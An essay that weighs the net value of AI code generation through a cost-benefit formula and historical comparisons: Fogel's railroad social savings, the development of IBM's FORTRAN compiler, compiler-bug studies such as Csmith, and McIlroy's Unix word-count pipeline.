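# The net value of AI code generation, judged against compilers, shells and IDEs

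## The argument that a useful tool need not be a necessary one

AI code generation is the writing of computer programs by a language model, a statistical system that learns from very large amounts of text, including program code, and produces new text in response to a request. Coding assistants suggest code while a person writes, or answer questions in a chat. Coding agents edit files, run commands and tests, and carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. Fred Brooks was already discussing "automatic programming" in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, by which he meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. *Let's talk about LLMs* notes that programmers now hear large language models (LLMs) promoted for more or less the same task.

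Three older tools offer a comparison. A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read into the instructions that a processor executes. A shell reads typed commands and starts other programs in response. An integrated development environment (IDE) puts a text editor, a debugger, a search across the whole body of code and other aids into one application. Programmers wrote working software before any of these existed, and the comparison supports a short argument:

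1. People wrote software without compilers, shells and IDEs, so nobody strictly needs these tools in order to write software.
2. At least one of the three was worth having all the same, because it gave programmers more than it cost them.
3. A tool can therefore be worth having for a job that people could do without it.
4. People can also write software without language models. That fact alone leaves open whether AI code generation is worth having.

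The argument is valid and rather modest. Its second premise has to hold for only one tool, so the conclusion would stand even if IDEs, say, turned out to have been a waste of money. The argument removes only the objection that we do not need AI code generation, and provides no reason in favour of it.

A tool is needed for a job, in the strict sense used here, if nobody can do the job without it. Whether a tool is needed therefore depends largely on how one describes the job. Two people can write a payroll program in raw machine instructions, given enough time, but perhaps not by Friday. With enough conditions about deadlines and staff, almost any tool becomes necessary, so people who disagree about whether programmers "need" a tool may have different jobs in mind.

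In *How I program with LLMs*, the programmer David Crawshaw (2025), a co-founder of the networking company Tailscale, asked whether a tool whose output is "mostly not wrong most of the time" could be a net benefit in his daily work. After a year of trying, he answered yes, for himself. He builds products, throws away a lot of code and moves between languages he half remembers. He warned that his observations would probably be useless to someone who spends more time proving a cryptographic routine secure than writing it.

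A year later he was less patient with doubters. In *Eight more months of agents* (2026), he compared hard opposition to language models with a demand to outlaw power tools in carpentry. He admires hand-tool work but argues that people need houses. This is the same argument applied to another trade, and its weakness is that everyone already agrees a power saw saves a framing team more than it costs. The comparison doesn't show whether a language model does the same for a given programmer, which is the point in dispute.

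### Counting the gains and the costs

The net value of a tool is what it adds to the work, minus all its costs, compared with the best available way of doing the same job without it. That best alternative is the baseline. For one programming job the sum is

net value = w × (T0 − T1) + ΔV − F − Δp × D

Here w is the cost of an hour of the programmer's time. T0 is the number of hours the job takes under the baseline, and T1 is the number with the tool, including time spent writing the request, checking the result, and waiting, if the wait keeps the programmer from other work. ΔV is any change in the value of the finished work, such as a gain from better tests or a loss because the owner understands the program less well. F is the fee for the tool. Δp is the added chance that a defect gets through, and D is what such a defect costs. Time lost to mistakes that the programmer catches is already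 counted in T1, so the last term covers only those that checking misses.

Suppose a job takes 5 hours by hand and 2.5 with the tool, and the finished program is equally valuable either way. An hour of work costs 100, the tool's fee is 10, and a defect costs 2,000. The tool saves 250 in time, or 240 after the fee. If it raises the chance of a defect by five percentage points, the expected loss from defects rises by 100 and the net value is 140. The net value falls to zero when the added risk reaches 12 points, since 12 per cent of 2,000 is 240.

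The programmer's experience can feel quite different from this average. Over a hundred such jobs, the programmer comes out 240 ahead ninety-five times and 1,760 behind five times, and the five bad cases may surface months after the work. Doubling the fee lowers the average by only 10, but raising T1 from 2.5 hours to 4, because the generated code is hard to read, lowers it by 150 and makes it slightly negative. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the adoption of language models in information systems and security work, builds on research that also finds accuracy and the cost of correcting errors more important to the tool's value than the price of the model.

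The formula has no term for need, so a tool can have net value without being necessary. The closest thing to need is the limiting case in which T0 has no finite value because nobody can do the job by hand. Even then, the tool may not be worth having, because the job may be worth less than the tool costs.

The same accounting applies to Crawshaw's question about a tool that is often wrong. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic professional tasks, estimated savings under a simple routine in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result, tries again if it is poor, and does the task by hand if no result is good enough. With a single try, if asking and reviewing take 1.5 hours and the model's work is good enough four times in five, the expected time is 1.5 hours plus one fifth of the 5 hours the task takes by hand, or 2.5 hours, as in the example above. If the fee and the defect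 risk stay the same, the tool breaks even at a success rate of 52 per cent. A model that fails almost half the time can therefore still be worth using, provided that the person can tell failure from success in much less time than the job would take by hand.

That proviso matters most, and it explains Crawshaw's advice to ask for work that is easy to verify. He gave the example of a small program to estimate the quartiles of a stream of numbers from a sample. The model's first version did not compile because it declared an unused variable. The compiler identified the line, and Crawshaw deleted it. The tests that came with the program looked like the ones he would have written, except that, as far as he could tell, the expected answers had not been calculated. He therefore asked for a second, very plain implementation and for tests that compared the two. One of the new tests broke a rule of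 the language, and the model repaired it after he pasted in the error message. By his rough count over a few weeks, the model made useful progress on more than 80 per cent of such tool errors without any insight from him.

Models have improved since 2024. Crawshaw reported in February 2026 that a model could write nine tenths of his code, up from a quarter a year earlier, though all of it still needed careful reading. At a start-up he used to split his time about evenly between reading and writing code, but he now estimated that he spent 95% of it reading and 5% writing. The time saved on writing is large, and nearly all the time that remains in T1 is spent checking.

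The formula covers a single job, so it leaves out the effort of learning to use the tool, which a programmer has to spread over many jobs. According to Crawshaw, this takes at least as much effort as learning to use a slide rule, with the added annoyance that the service keeps changing.

### Fogel's railroads

Economic historians had a version of this dispute in the 1960s, about a much bigger tool. Most of them held that railroads had been indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. Robert Fogel, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), asked instead what the country would have lost by doing without them. His measure was the "social saving". Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the additional cost that a society would bear if it kept up all its present activity but had to go back to the older technology:

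social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity after the innovation

This is the time-saving term of the formula above, applied to a whole country. The old cost is the baseline, and Fogel's estimate of it allowed for the canals that America might have built without railroads. Using detailed topographical maps, he laid out 37 more canals, totalling about 5,000 miles, that he thought would have covered their costs if railroads had never come.

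Fogel estimated that railroads saved at most 4.7 per cent of gross national product in 1890, counting all freight but not passengers. Reviewing his book decades later, the economic historian Lance Davis wrote that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 on 31 March of the same year. Fogel meant his estimate to make the railroads seem less important. It also supports the argument that a tool can be useful without being necessary, since nearly a twentieth of a large economy is a great deal to gain from something the country could have done without.

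Fogel's estimate of the railroad's value depended heavily on the baseline. When he compared railroads with canals, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions came to about 1 per cent of national income. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have exceeded a third. A study of AI code generation can likewise compare the model with a programmer typing everything from scratch, or with one who has a good IDE, libraries and a search engine, and the first comparison will make the model look more valuable.

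Fogel also warned against judging a technology's value by how widely it is used. A railroad slightly cheaper than a canal, and otherwise a perfect substitute, would have taken all the traffic while adding almost no value. Albert Fishlow's parallel study found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the total saving, because canals already served those routes well. The valuable lines were those that replaced wagons. By the same reasoning, the share of a company's code that a model writes is weak evidence of the model's value.

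The most damaging criticism of Fogel's estimate is that a social saving leaves out some of the gains from railroads. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used county records of American manufacturing and found that high markups, scarce credit and similar distortions kept factories too small, so an extra dollar of materials or labour yielded more than a dollar of goods. Cheap transport led these factories to expand, which brought gains beyond the savings on freight. With the population held fixed, they estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railroads, on top of the 2.7 per cent that they take from Fogel for transport costs. The loss rises to 27 per cent if the population would have been smaller without railroads. Fogel presented his figure as an upper bound, but it is not one in an economy with such distortions.

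The formula for a single programming job has the same gap. If cheaper software lets a sales department or a laboratory do more, ΔV will not include that benefit unless somebody measures effects outside the programming work.

A social saving can also err in the other direction, because it values every unit at its old cost, including units that nobody would have bought at that price. Fogel met this problem with remote farmland, where hauling a crop by wagon could cost many times what the crop was worth. A railroad cannot be worth more to a field than the field's harvest. Crawshaw says that he now has many more small programs than before, because an agent can often build one from a line that he would once have left on a to-do list. If such a program would have taken five hours by hand, the fact that he had not written it suggests that it was worth less to him than the 500 that a social saving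 would record. The baseline for a program like this is going without it.

### Where the argument goes wrong in use

A tool can be valuable without being necessary, for the reasons already given. But a useful tool is not always a net gain, because it can save time on every job and still lose money overall.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the break-even point for a case of this kind, using an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants and GPT-4, a model from 2023. The experimenters had picked a task that they expected to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers in every hundred. Dividing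 the time saved by the increase in the error rate shows that the model was worth using only if the firm could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is longer than the whole task took by hand. For consultants who had the model without the introduction, the figure was 49 minutes. Current models are far stronger, so these error rates are a poor guide to their performance, but the same calculation works for any model. In the programming example, dividing 240 by 0.05 shows that the tool is worth using as long as a defect costs less than 4,800.

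A subtler mistake is to conclude that a tool can do no harm because anyone can decline to use it. Some people do decline, such as the programmer Artyom Bologov, who bought no AI subscriptions when his employer introduced a budget for them. People would use the tool only where it helps, and it would do no harm, if they judged their tasks correctly and bore all the consequences themselves.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose that half of a programmer's jobs are like the one above, with a net value of 140. On the other half, the tool adds half an hour of work, which, with the same fee and defect risk, results in a loss of 160. A programmer who can tell the two apart uses the tool only on the good half and gains an average of 70 per job, while one who cannot, and uses the same tool on everything, loses an average of 10. Programmers do make such mistakes, even about their own speed. In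 a randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The second condition fails whenever someone other than the programmer bears the harm. If the tool raises the risk of a defect by 15 percentage points and the harm falls on customers or on the team that maintains the program, the net value is minus 60 overall but plus 240 for the programmer. The programmer will keep using the tool, which is reasonable from their point of view. Colleagues who have to review more code are similarly affected. Declining to use the tool can also put a programmer at a disadvantage, since a manager may already have set the deadline on the assumption that everyone uses AI.

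### Would better languages do the job instead?

The most serious version of "we do not need it" comes from programmers who think that the models solve a problem that should not exist. Much of what models write is boilerplate, repetitive code that a language or library requires but that isn't specific to the program. Bologov, in *LLMs, But Only Because Your Tech SUCKS*, names an older remedy for each of the usual uses of a model. Macros, short definitions that expand into longer code, handle boilerplate. Recorded keystrokes reshape lists of data. An interactive environment that lets a programmer inspect and change a running program makes testing easier, and good documentation and a trustworthy search engine cover most of the rest. Lea (2026), in *Boilerplate is a Solved Problem*, adds templates, simple text-replacement commands and plain copying, and stresses that such methods are fast and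 predictable. This is a strong point under the formula, because a predictable transformation takes very little effort to check.

All of this concerns T0. Suppose that macros cut the five-hour job to two hours. The tool, at 2.5 hours, now loses 160, and Bologov, who works in Lisp and Clojure with an editor built for automation, may well be right to leave the budget unspent. But a programmer with a large Java system and no say over its language still faces five hours, so the tool is still worth 140 to them. The baseline is the best *available* alternative, and a language that an employer will not adopt is not available. Better languages change the baseline and can change the answer, but the same test still applies.

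A better abstraction does not always save work, either. Crawshaw points out that people must learn shared code, and that it accumulates features most of them never use. To connect a program to Google's Gemini model, he skipped the official library, whose documentation ran to 1,155 lines, and used a model to help write a 200-line replacement that did the one thing he wanted.

A second form of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns the future baseline. AI Productivity's *The Case Against LLM Code Generation as a Long-Term Strategy* summarises the developer Boris Buyukliev's argument that models make the problem worse by removing the pressure to fix it. A programmer who posts as itamarst illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in which coding assistants arrived when programmers still had to reserve and release memory by hand. The assistants would have written the code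 for this, early users would have been delighted, and perhaps nobody would have invented garbage collection, which makes that code unnecessary and prevents a whole class of errors.

AI Productivity replies that languages improve over decades while programmers have products to deliver now. That is a fair defence of the individual programmer, who loses nothing by using the tool today. The worry remains, however, because the loss would fall on later programmers, who would inherit a worse baseline and never see the better one. If the effect is real, it should count against the net value of AI code generation, but a thought experiment cannot show how large it is. The effect could also run the other way, since a model that reduces the work of writing code can help to build new languages and libraries too.

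The objection does expose a limit in the comparison with older tools. Compilers and shells are the kind of remedy that Bologov and Lea recommend, since they let a programmer state something once, briefly, and have a machine carry it out the same way every time. Someone can therefore praise the compiler and reject the language model without contradiction.

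## The FORTRAN compiler, 1954 to 1958

The compiler is the oldest of the three tools, and there are figures for what one early compiler took to build and what it saved. A group at IBM led by John Backus developed it between 1954 and 1957 for the company's 704 computer, together with FORTRAN (from "formula translating"), a language for scientific calculation. Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that almost everyone before 1954 programmed in machine language or assembly language. Assembly language replaces the numbers in machine instructions with short names, but the programmer still has to write each instruction, so both count as hand coding.

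### From a formula to machine instructions

Backus's *Programming in America in the 1950s* describes existing programs as unreadable to anyone but their writers, so a hand coder started each job with only a problem and a machine manual. Much of the effort went into dealing with the machine's oddities. IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, in use until about 1952, could store 150 words and read the rest of its data from loops of punched paper tape. One calculation alternated between wrong and right results until somebody found a half twist in the tape loop, which had made the machine read the numbers backwards on every second pass.

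FORTRAN let the programmer write something close to ordinary algebra instead. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), gave this statement as their first example. It computes one root of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0:

    ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF calls a square-root routine. To do this by hand, a programmer would first put the steps in order: halve B and keep the result, square it, subtract A times C, take the square root, subtract the half of B, and divide by A. Each step would take at least one machine instruction. The programmer would also have to choose a memory location for each intermediate result that had to be kept, and remember what was stored there.

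The compiler works out the same order from the formula. It scans the statement once and gives each operation a level number, based on the brackets and the usual rules about which operations come first, so that carrying out the operations in order of level gives the right sequence. It then removes waste by computing B/2.0 once, although the formula contains it twice, and by squaring the result with a multiplication. If the exponent were 2.01, the program would need a slower general routine for powers.

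Most of the compiler dealt with loops and tables, which were harder to translate than formulas and where a careless translation could waste far more time. The obvious way to find the entry in row I and column J of a table requires a multiplication every time. A good hand coder avoids this by adding a fixed amount to the previous address, and the compiler had to work out when that shortcut was safe. The 704 had only three index registers, fast counters that keep track of such addresses. The compiler first wrote the program as though the number of registers were unlimited. It then simulated the program's flow, using random numbers for the branches, to estimate how often each part would run. Finally, it assigned the three real registers so that most of the loading and storing happened in the parts that ran least.

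### Why programmers expected it to fail

In 1954 people called any aid of this kind "automatic programming", and programmers had tried enough of it to be doubtful. The existing systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Programmers also knew from their own work how much ingenuity a fast program took, and concluded that no machine could supply it. Promoters had added to the doubt by claiming that their systems had "almost human abilities" to understand what a user wanted. Backus wrote that closer inspection often revealed a complicated clerical aid, full of exceptions and hard to use. He compared some of the promoters to snake oil sellers, though he added that what they sold sometimes worked.

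Professional pride was also a factor. Backus described programmers of the time as a "priesthood", some of whom opposed even the use of decimal numbers because it would make programming accessible to outsiders. At MIT, Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler for algebraic formulas running by January 1954. The compiler slowed their machine about tenfold and attracted little attention.

In its preliminary report of November 1954, the FORTRAN group announced that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and that compiled programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones. For two years, the group kept telling customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. In a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus conceded that the scepticism "was not really unreasonable". The compiler met the claim about speed but did not virtually eliminate debugging.

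The 704's hardware made the speed claim harder to meet. Older computers had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, the kind that handles very large and very small numbers, so programs spent most of their time in slow software routines that did it instead. Suppose a hand-coded program spends 90 seconds on such arithmetic and 10 on housekeeping, such as counting loops and finding table entries. An inefficient compiler that triples the housekeeping makes the program 20 per cent slower, which users might accept. The 704 did the arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. On that machine the hand-coded program takes 19 seconds and the compiled one 39, so the same extra housekeeping doubles the running time.

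### Slower programs at a lower cost

Backus proposed the project for economic reasons. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging used between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could thus account for three quarters of the cost of running a computer, and the share would rise as machines became cheaper.

Backus had already built one tool on this reasoning. *The IBM 701 Speedcoding System*, which he presented in September 1953, described a program that made IBM's 701 behave like a slower but more convenient computer, with floating-point arithmetic and simpler input and output. Speedcoding was an interpreter, so each time a program ran, it read the program's instructions one by one and carried out each with several of the 701's own. Backus justified slowing down a very fast machine by the programming time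 it saved. He said that many problems that might take two weeks or more to program in the 701's own language took a few hours in Speedcoding. One customer prepared a whole problem from the manual alone, brought it to IBM's New York centre already punched on cards, and got his results with very little help.

In the net value formula, Speedcoding raised the fee, which here is machine time, but saved more in programmer hours. Backus said only that it would "often" be cheaper, particularly for small problems. People ran jobs on it that took from three minutes to a hundred hours. Backus later called its design a "curious jumble of compromises", but many of the eighteen 701 installations used it.

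Backus was less willing to give up speed with FORTRAN. He feared that programmers would reject it if, in its first months, an ordinary scientific program ran only half as fast as the hand-coded version. A rough calculation shows which users would have had reason to reject it. If a compiler cuts the cost of programming and debugging to a quarter, as FORTRAN later did by one set of records, but doubles the cost of running the finished program, it saves money as long as running the finished program makes up less than about 43 per cent of the total cost of the hand-coded job. By Backus's figures the average share was between 25 and 38 per cent, so even a half-speed FORTRAN would have saved money at a typical centre. But the 704's main customers were aerospace companies with very large calculations, and the same compiler would have lost money on a program that ran for weeks.

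### What FORTRAN saved

The 1957 paper contains one case history, of a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave wrong results. The programmer traced the error to one of his own statements using only the output, rewrote the statement and recompiled, and the program was then correct. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the result would not have run appreciably faster.

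Backus and his colleagues chose this job, and warned that such a history seldom gives a good measure of a system's usefulness. The choice seems favourable to FORTRAN, since the job produced about 21 instructions per statement, while the group's early programs ranged from about 4 to 20 and the average a year later was 7. (The thousand instructions may include library routines, which the other counts leave out.) The three days are the programmer's estimate for coding the job by hand, which he never did. By that estimate, and taking a day as eight hours, FORTRAN made him six times as fast at coding, or only twice as fast if the time spent on the course is included. The failed run is perhaps the most convincing detail, because he found and fixed the mistake without reading any of the thousand instructions.

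Backus's *Automatic Programming* gave better evidence in 1958. Most installations did not know accurately what programming cost them, but the Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of contract programming, had kept careful records of programmers' time and machine time for many jobs. According to those records, a debugged instruction produced with FORTRAN cost about a quarter as much as one written in symbolic machine language. A compiler could lower the cost per instruction just by producing longer programs, but Backus reported that compiled programs were about as long as hand-coded ones and ran at about the same speed. Programming and debugging made up between a half and three quarters of the cost of solving a problem with hand-written code, so a fourfold reduction in their cost would lower the total by 38 to 56 per cent.

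The baseline is fair, because a competent 704 programmer would otherwise have used symbolic machine language. But nobody assigned jobs to the two methods at random. Programmers may have kept FORTRAN for the jobs that suited it, a selection effect that would exaggerate the saving. Selection could also have worked against FORTRAN, if managers gave it to their beginners. The group had hoped to reduce the work to less than a fifth, and the recorded saving is easier to believe because it fell somewhat short of that.

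By then FORTRAN was in wide use. In an April 1958 survey of twenty-six installations, more than half used it for most of their problems, and almost all used it for something. Some sixty installations had a total of 66 machines that could run it, and recent reports suggested that it was producing over half of their new instructions. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors when FORTRAN arrived there, said in remarks printed with the *Transcript of Question and Answer Session* that it was eventually used for virtually all of his laboratory's computing. Fogel's warning about railroads applies to these figures, since a tool that is only slightly better can take over most of the work. They are stronger evidence of FORTRAN's value alongside the cost records than they would be alone.

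Some of the gain went to people who had not been programmers. Courses of one to three days were enough to get beginners started, and engineers could program their own calculations. A comparison of costs per instruction leaves out this benefit, because without FORTRAN many of these people would have had no hand-coded program to compare with.

### The early compiler's faults

IBM sent the compiler to customers in April 1957, before it was really finished. One deck of about 2,000 punched cards reached Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory without a label or instructions. The staff guessed what it was, loaded it and tried a small test program. The compiler reported a missing comma in a particular statement. They added the comma, and the program printed 28 pages of correct results, with a few layout errors. Backus thought this was probably the laboratory's last trouble-free run for a long time. He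 dated it to 20 April, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 19th* puts it a day earlier.

Users all over the country reported faults by telegram, letter and telephone until late summer. One member of the group collected the reports, passed each to whoever had written the faulty part of the compiler, and sent correction cards to every installation. Users often had to debug their own programs while the group was still debugging the compiler.

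The compiler gave them little help with this. The group had expected FORTRAN to eliminate most debugging, so the first version did little to check statements for errors. Some error messages were as clear as the one about the comma, but others were cryptic. Compiling was also slow. According to Backus and Heising's *FORTRAN* (1964), the 704 took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP. One large early program took 20 minutes, half of which the compiler spent planning the use of index registers that the program didn't need. Until FORTRAN II let users compile parts of a program separately in 1958, changing one statement meant recompiling the whole program.

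Much of this waste came from the effort to make finished programs fast. Backus later urged IBM to offer a second, quick compiler without optimisation, for debugging and short jobs. He failed to persuade the developers of FORTRAN IV, who thought one compiler could both compile quickly and produce fast programs.

### Why programmers trust compilers that have bugs

Compilers still contain errors. If a compiler crashes, the programmer at least knows something is wrong. A miscompilation is worse because the compiler silently translates a correct program into instructions that do something else.

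Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such errors with a tool called Csmith, as they report in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith generates random programs in C, the language used to write most operating systems. Each program prints a checksum of the result of its computation. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong. It was hard to generate programs with only one correct meaning, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose behaviour it leaves undefined and 52 where a compiler may choose between options. A program that depended on any of these could give different results even if every compiler was correct.

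*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found with Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs. Every compiler tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. One five-line example checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The GCC compiler that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it to return true, because of a fault in Ubuntu's modified copy that was not in the original GCC. By November 2013, Csmith had found 481 bugs, about 120 of them miscompilations, according to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019). Su's *EMI Testing* reports over 1,000 bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM, found by another method of random testing, and notes that GCC 4.9 miscompiled the Linux kernel in 2014.

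CompCert, a compiler for C, did much better. Its designers had proved mathematically that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), reported errors in the "middle end" of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The middle end improves a program after the compiler reads it and before it produces machine instructions. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

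The proof covered only part of CompCert, however, and the same tests had earlier found wrong code caused by the unproved parts. John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, has pointed out that a proof also depends on a correct description of the C language and of the processor. People write those descriptions, so they can contain mistakes. Regehr recommends testing even a compiler with a correctness proof.

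Most programmers today use compilers that have no such proof, and seldom read the instructions those compilers produce. They mostly rely on trust that others established. According to Backus and Heising, users of the 704 inspected the compiled programs, found them acceptable and only then slowly came to rely on the system.

Programmers have decent grounds for trusting compilers. Csmith was good at finding bugs partly because it wrote programs with combinations of features that ordinary code rarely contains. Ordinary code uses parts of the compiler that many people have already tested. A compiler also normally makes the same mistake each time it gets the same program, so the person who finds a bug can send in the example, and one repair then serves everyone. The developers of GCC and LLVM fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported. Until a bug is fixed, a programmer can often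 avoid it by turning off optimisation for a file or two. Testing a finished program also tests the compiler's work.

A count of bugs doesn't measure how often ordinary programs run into one. If the compiler caused a defect like the one in the earlier example, which cost 2,000, in one of every ten thousand jobs, the expected loss would be 0.2 per job. That is tiny beside the time saved, and checking the compiled instructions of every job would cost far more. The balance is different for people whose programs rely on less-tested parts of the compiler. The developers of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, told users that most problems in compiling it came from the compiler. Someone who has proved an aircraft's control software correct also has good reason to worry, since a faulty compiler can introduce errors that the proof doesn't cover.

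### Need and net value

FORTRAN was not strictly necessary, since programmers were already writing the same kinds of program by hand, and their programs ran about as fast as compiled ones. But users working on a program to prove geometry theorems, and on another to play chess, told Backus that writing them in machine code would have been "virtually impossible". They expected the geometry program to come to about 16,000 machine instructions. The FORTRAN compiler itself had about 25,000, and its makers had to write it without FORTRAN. A program as long as the geometry one could therefore be written by hand, though not by a small team that also had to work on the geometry.

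The compiler took 18 man-years to build. If one year of programming in FORTRAN did the work of four by hand, it saved three, so six programmer-years of FORTRAN work saved as much labor as the compiler took to build. Across sixty installations, that is about five weeks of one programmer's time at each. This estimate leaves out the machine time IBM used and the months of repairs afterwards, but the savings were large enough to make up for a good deal of both. Alan Perlis, whose group produced a simpler compiler for a smaller IBM machine, used to tease Backus that FORTRAN had taken 25 man-years when one of his graduate students had written a compiler in a summer. Even 25 man-years would have been made up for by a little over eight programmer-years of FORTRAN work. For scientific work on the 704, the compiler's net value was clearly positive, even if the fourfold estimate is somewhat high.

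Backus himself came to think FORTRAN had done further harm that no installation's records could show. By 1978 he regarded FORTRAN and the languages that followed it as too close to the workings of the machine, and thought it "unfortunate" that they had dominated programming for twenty years, because their familiarity would make better styles harder to adopt. This is again the worry about a worse future baseline. He also believed that far more powerful languages would already be in use if anyone had found a way to make them run efficiently enough, so in his view FORTRAN's success was only part of what held them back.

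## The Unix shell

A compiler reduces the work of writing a program, but a shell often lets people avoid writing one by joining programs that already exist. The shell reads a typed command, finds the program with that name, starts it and passes on any options and file names that follow. Unix is an operating system that a small group at Bell Labs began around 1969. In Unix and later systems modelled on it, such as Linux, a vertical bar between two commands sends the output of the first program to the input of the second. Programmers call this connection a pipe, and a chain of programs joined this way a pipeline. They can also save a series of commands in a file, called a shell script, and run the file as one command.

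### Counting words in 1986

The best-known pipeline comes from *A Literate Program* (1986), by Jon Bentley, Donald Knuth and Doug McIlroy, an instalment of Bentley's magazine column on programming. The problem was to print the k most common words in a text and their counts, starting with the most frequent. McIlroy, who had headed the Bell Labs department where Unix began, solved it with six short commands. The table shows what each command does to the text "The cat saw the dog. The dog ran." when k is 2.

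| Command | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `tr -cs A-Za-z '\n'` | Turns each run of characters that are not letters into one line break | The, cat, saw, the, dog, The, dog, ran |
| `tr A-Z a-z` | Changes capitals to small letters | the, cat, saw, the, dog, the, dog, ran |
| `sort` | Puts the lines in alphabetical order | cat, dog, dog, ran, saw, the, the, the |
| `uniq -c` | Merges neighbouring lines that are identical and counts them | 1 cat, 2 dog, 1 ran, 1 saw, 3 the |
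| `sort -rn` | Sorts by number, largest first | 3 the, 2 dog, 1 saw, 1 ran, 1 cat |
| `sed ${1}q` | Stops after the number of lines the user asked for | 3 the, 2 dog |

The first sort is necessary because `uniq` compares each line only with the one before it. McIlroy reported that he wrote the pipeline on the spot and that it worked the first time. It took 30 seconds to process 10,000 words on a VAX-11/750, a minicomputer of the period.

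Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program of about eight pages. It kept the words in a trie, a tree that branches at each letter, so that "bent" is one step beyond "ben". A simple trie wastes memory because most of the 26 possible branches at any point are unused. Knuth packed the sets of branches into one large table, with entries from one set filling the gaps in another. When a new word needed a place that was already taken, the program moved a set elsewhere.

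McIlroy admired the data structure and the clarity of the explanation but thought the program was poor engineering, calling it an "industrial-strength Faberge egg". Knuth had built the definition of a word, the treatment of capitals and the sorting into a single program, so anyone who wanted to count Norwegian words would have to alter it in several places. In the pipeline, they would change the first two commands.

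Knuth was demonstrating literate programming, his method of writing a program as an explanation for human readers, in whatever order suits the explanation. Six lines that called other people's programs would have given him almost nothing to demonstrate. He was not competing with the shell, though people often retell the episode as a contest that the shell won. According to *Literate Programming* (Bentley and Knuth, 1986), Bentley had asked for any spare program that he could print. Knuth thought this too easy a test and told Bentley to choose the problem. Bentley picked an exercise from his classes on data structures.

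No rival solution existed when Knuth wrote his. McIlroy (2025) recalled in *Perkin-Elmer Sort/Merge II vs Unix sort(1)* that he decided to write the critique after proofreading the column. He had conceded in 1989 that it was "a little unfair", and Bentley had accepted responsibility for choosing the problem when he printed the critique.

The lengths are also hard to compare. Hillel Wayne, in *Donald Knuth Was Framed*, points out that one of Knuth's pages defines the problem, one is an index, another deals with shortcomings of the Pascal language, and nearly four build the trie. McIlroy's six lines don't include the code of `tr`, `sort`, `uniq` and `sed`, which Unix programmers had written and improved over many years. McIlroy had also already written a spelling checker along similar lines. When someone later described the pipeline as genius, McIlroy (2017), in *Discuss of style and design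 of computer programs from a user standpoint*, credited experience instead.

Wayne adds that counting words suits the shell almost perfectly. He suggests a harder task, which is to find the most common pairs of words and print the Levenshtein distance between the words in each pair (the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other). Diomidis Spinellis, in *Was Knuth Really Framed by Jon Bentley?*, does this with nine commands, the last of which calls an existing Perl module to calculate the distance. Spinellis regards such reuse as the whole idea of the Unix command line, and it seems a fair answer to Wayne, provided someone has already written the part one needs.

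### Where the shell is worth having

None of these jobs requires a shell. A file manager can copy and rename files, a spreadsheet can sort and count, and an ordinary programming language can do the rest. *Performance comparison* (Hoyt, 2021) collects solutions to a close variant of the word-count problem in more than twenty languages. Hoyt's simple Python version has six lines, excluding imports, making it as short as McIlroy's pipeline.

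The Python program is also faster. On a 43-megabyte file containing ten copies of the King James Bible, the simple shell version took 14.81 seconds and the Python one 2.21. Hoyt cut the shell's time to 1.83 seconds by giving `sort` more memory and turning off its rules for sorting international text, while a tuned Python version took 1.33. If the simple pipeline took five minutes less to write than the Python program, a user would have to run it about 24 times on a file of this size before its slower speed cancelled out the time saved. But someone fluent in Python might not save those five minutes. As with Fogel's railroads, the result depends heavily on the baseline. The pipeline looks impressive compared with eight pages of Pascal, but it is only slightly more convenient than six lines of Python.

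The shell is most useful for jobs so small that a program is hardly worth writing. McIlroy doubted that anyone would often need this exact word count, though similar problems might well come up. A quick pipeline gives an answer immediately, and the answer may show that nobody needs a better program. If somebody does, the pipeline is a starting point. McIlroy noticed that sorting took nearly all the running time, and that removing duplicates early would discard 85 per cent of a 10,888-word document. He estimated that counting the words in a table, as Knuth had, would make the job about ten times as fast.

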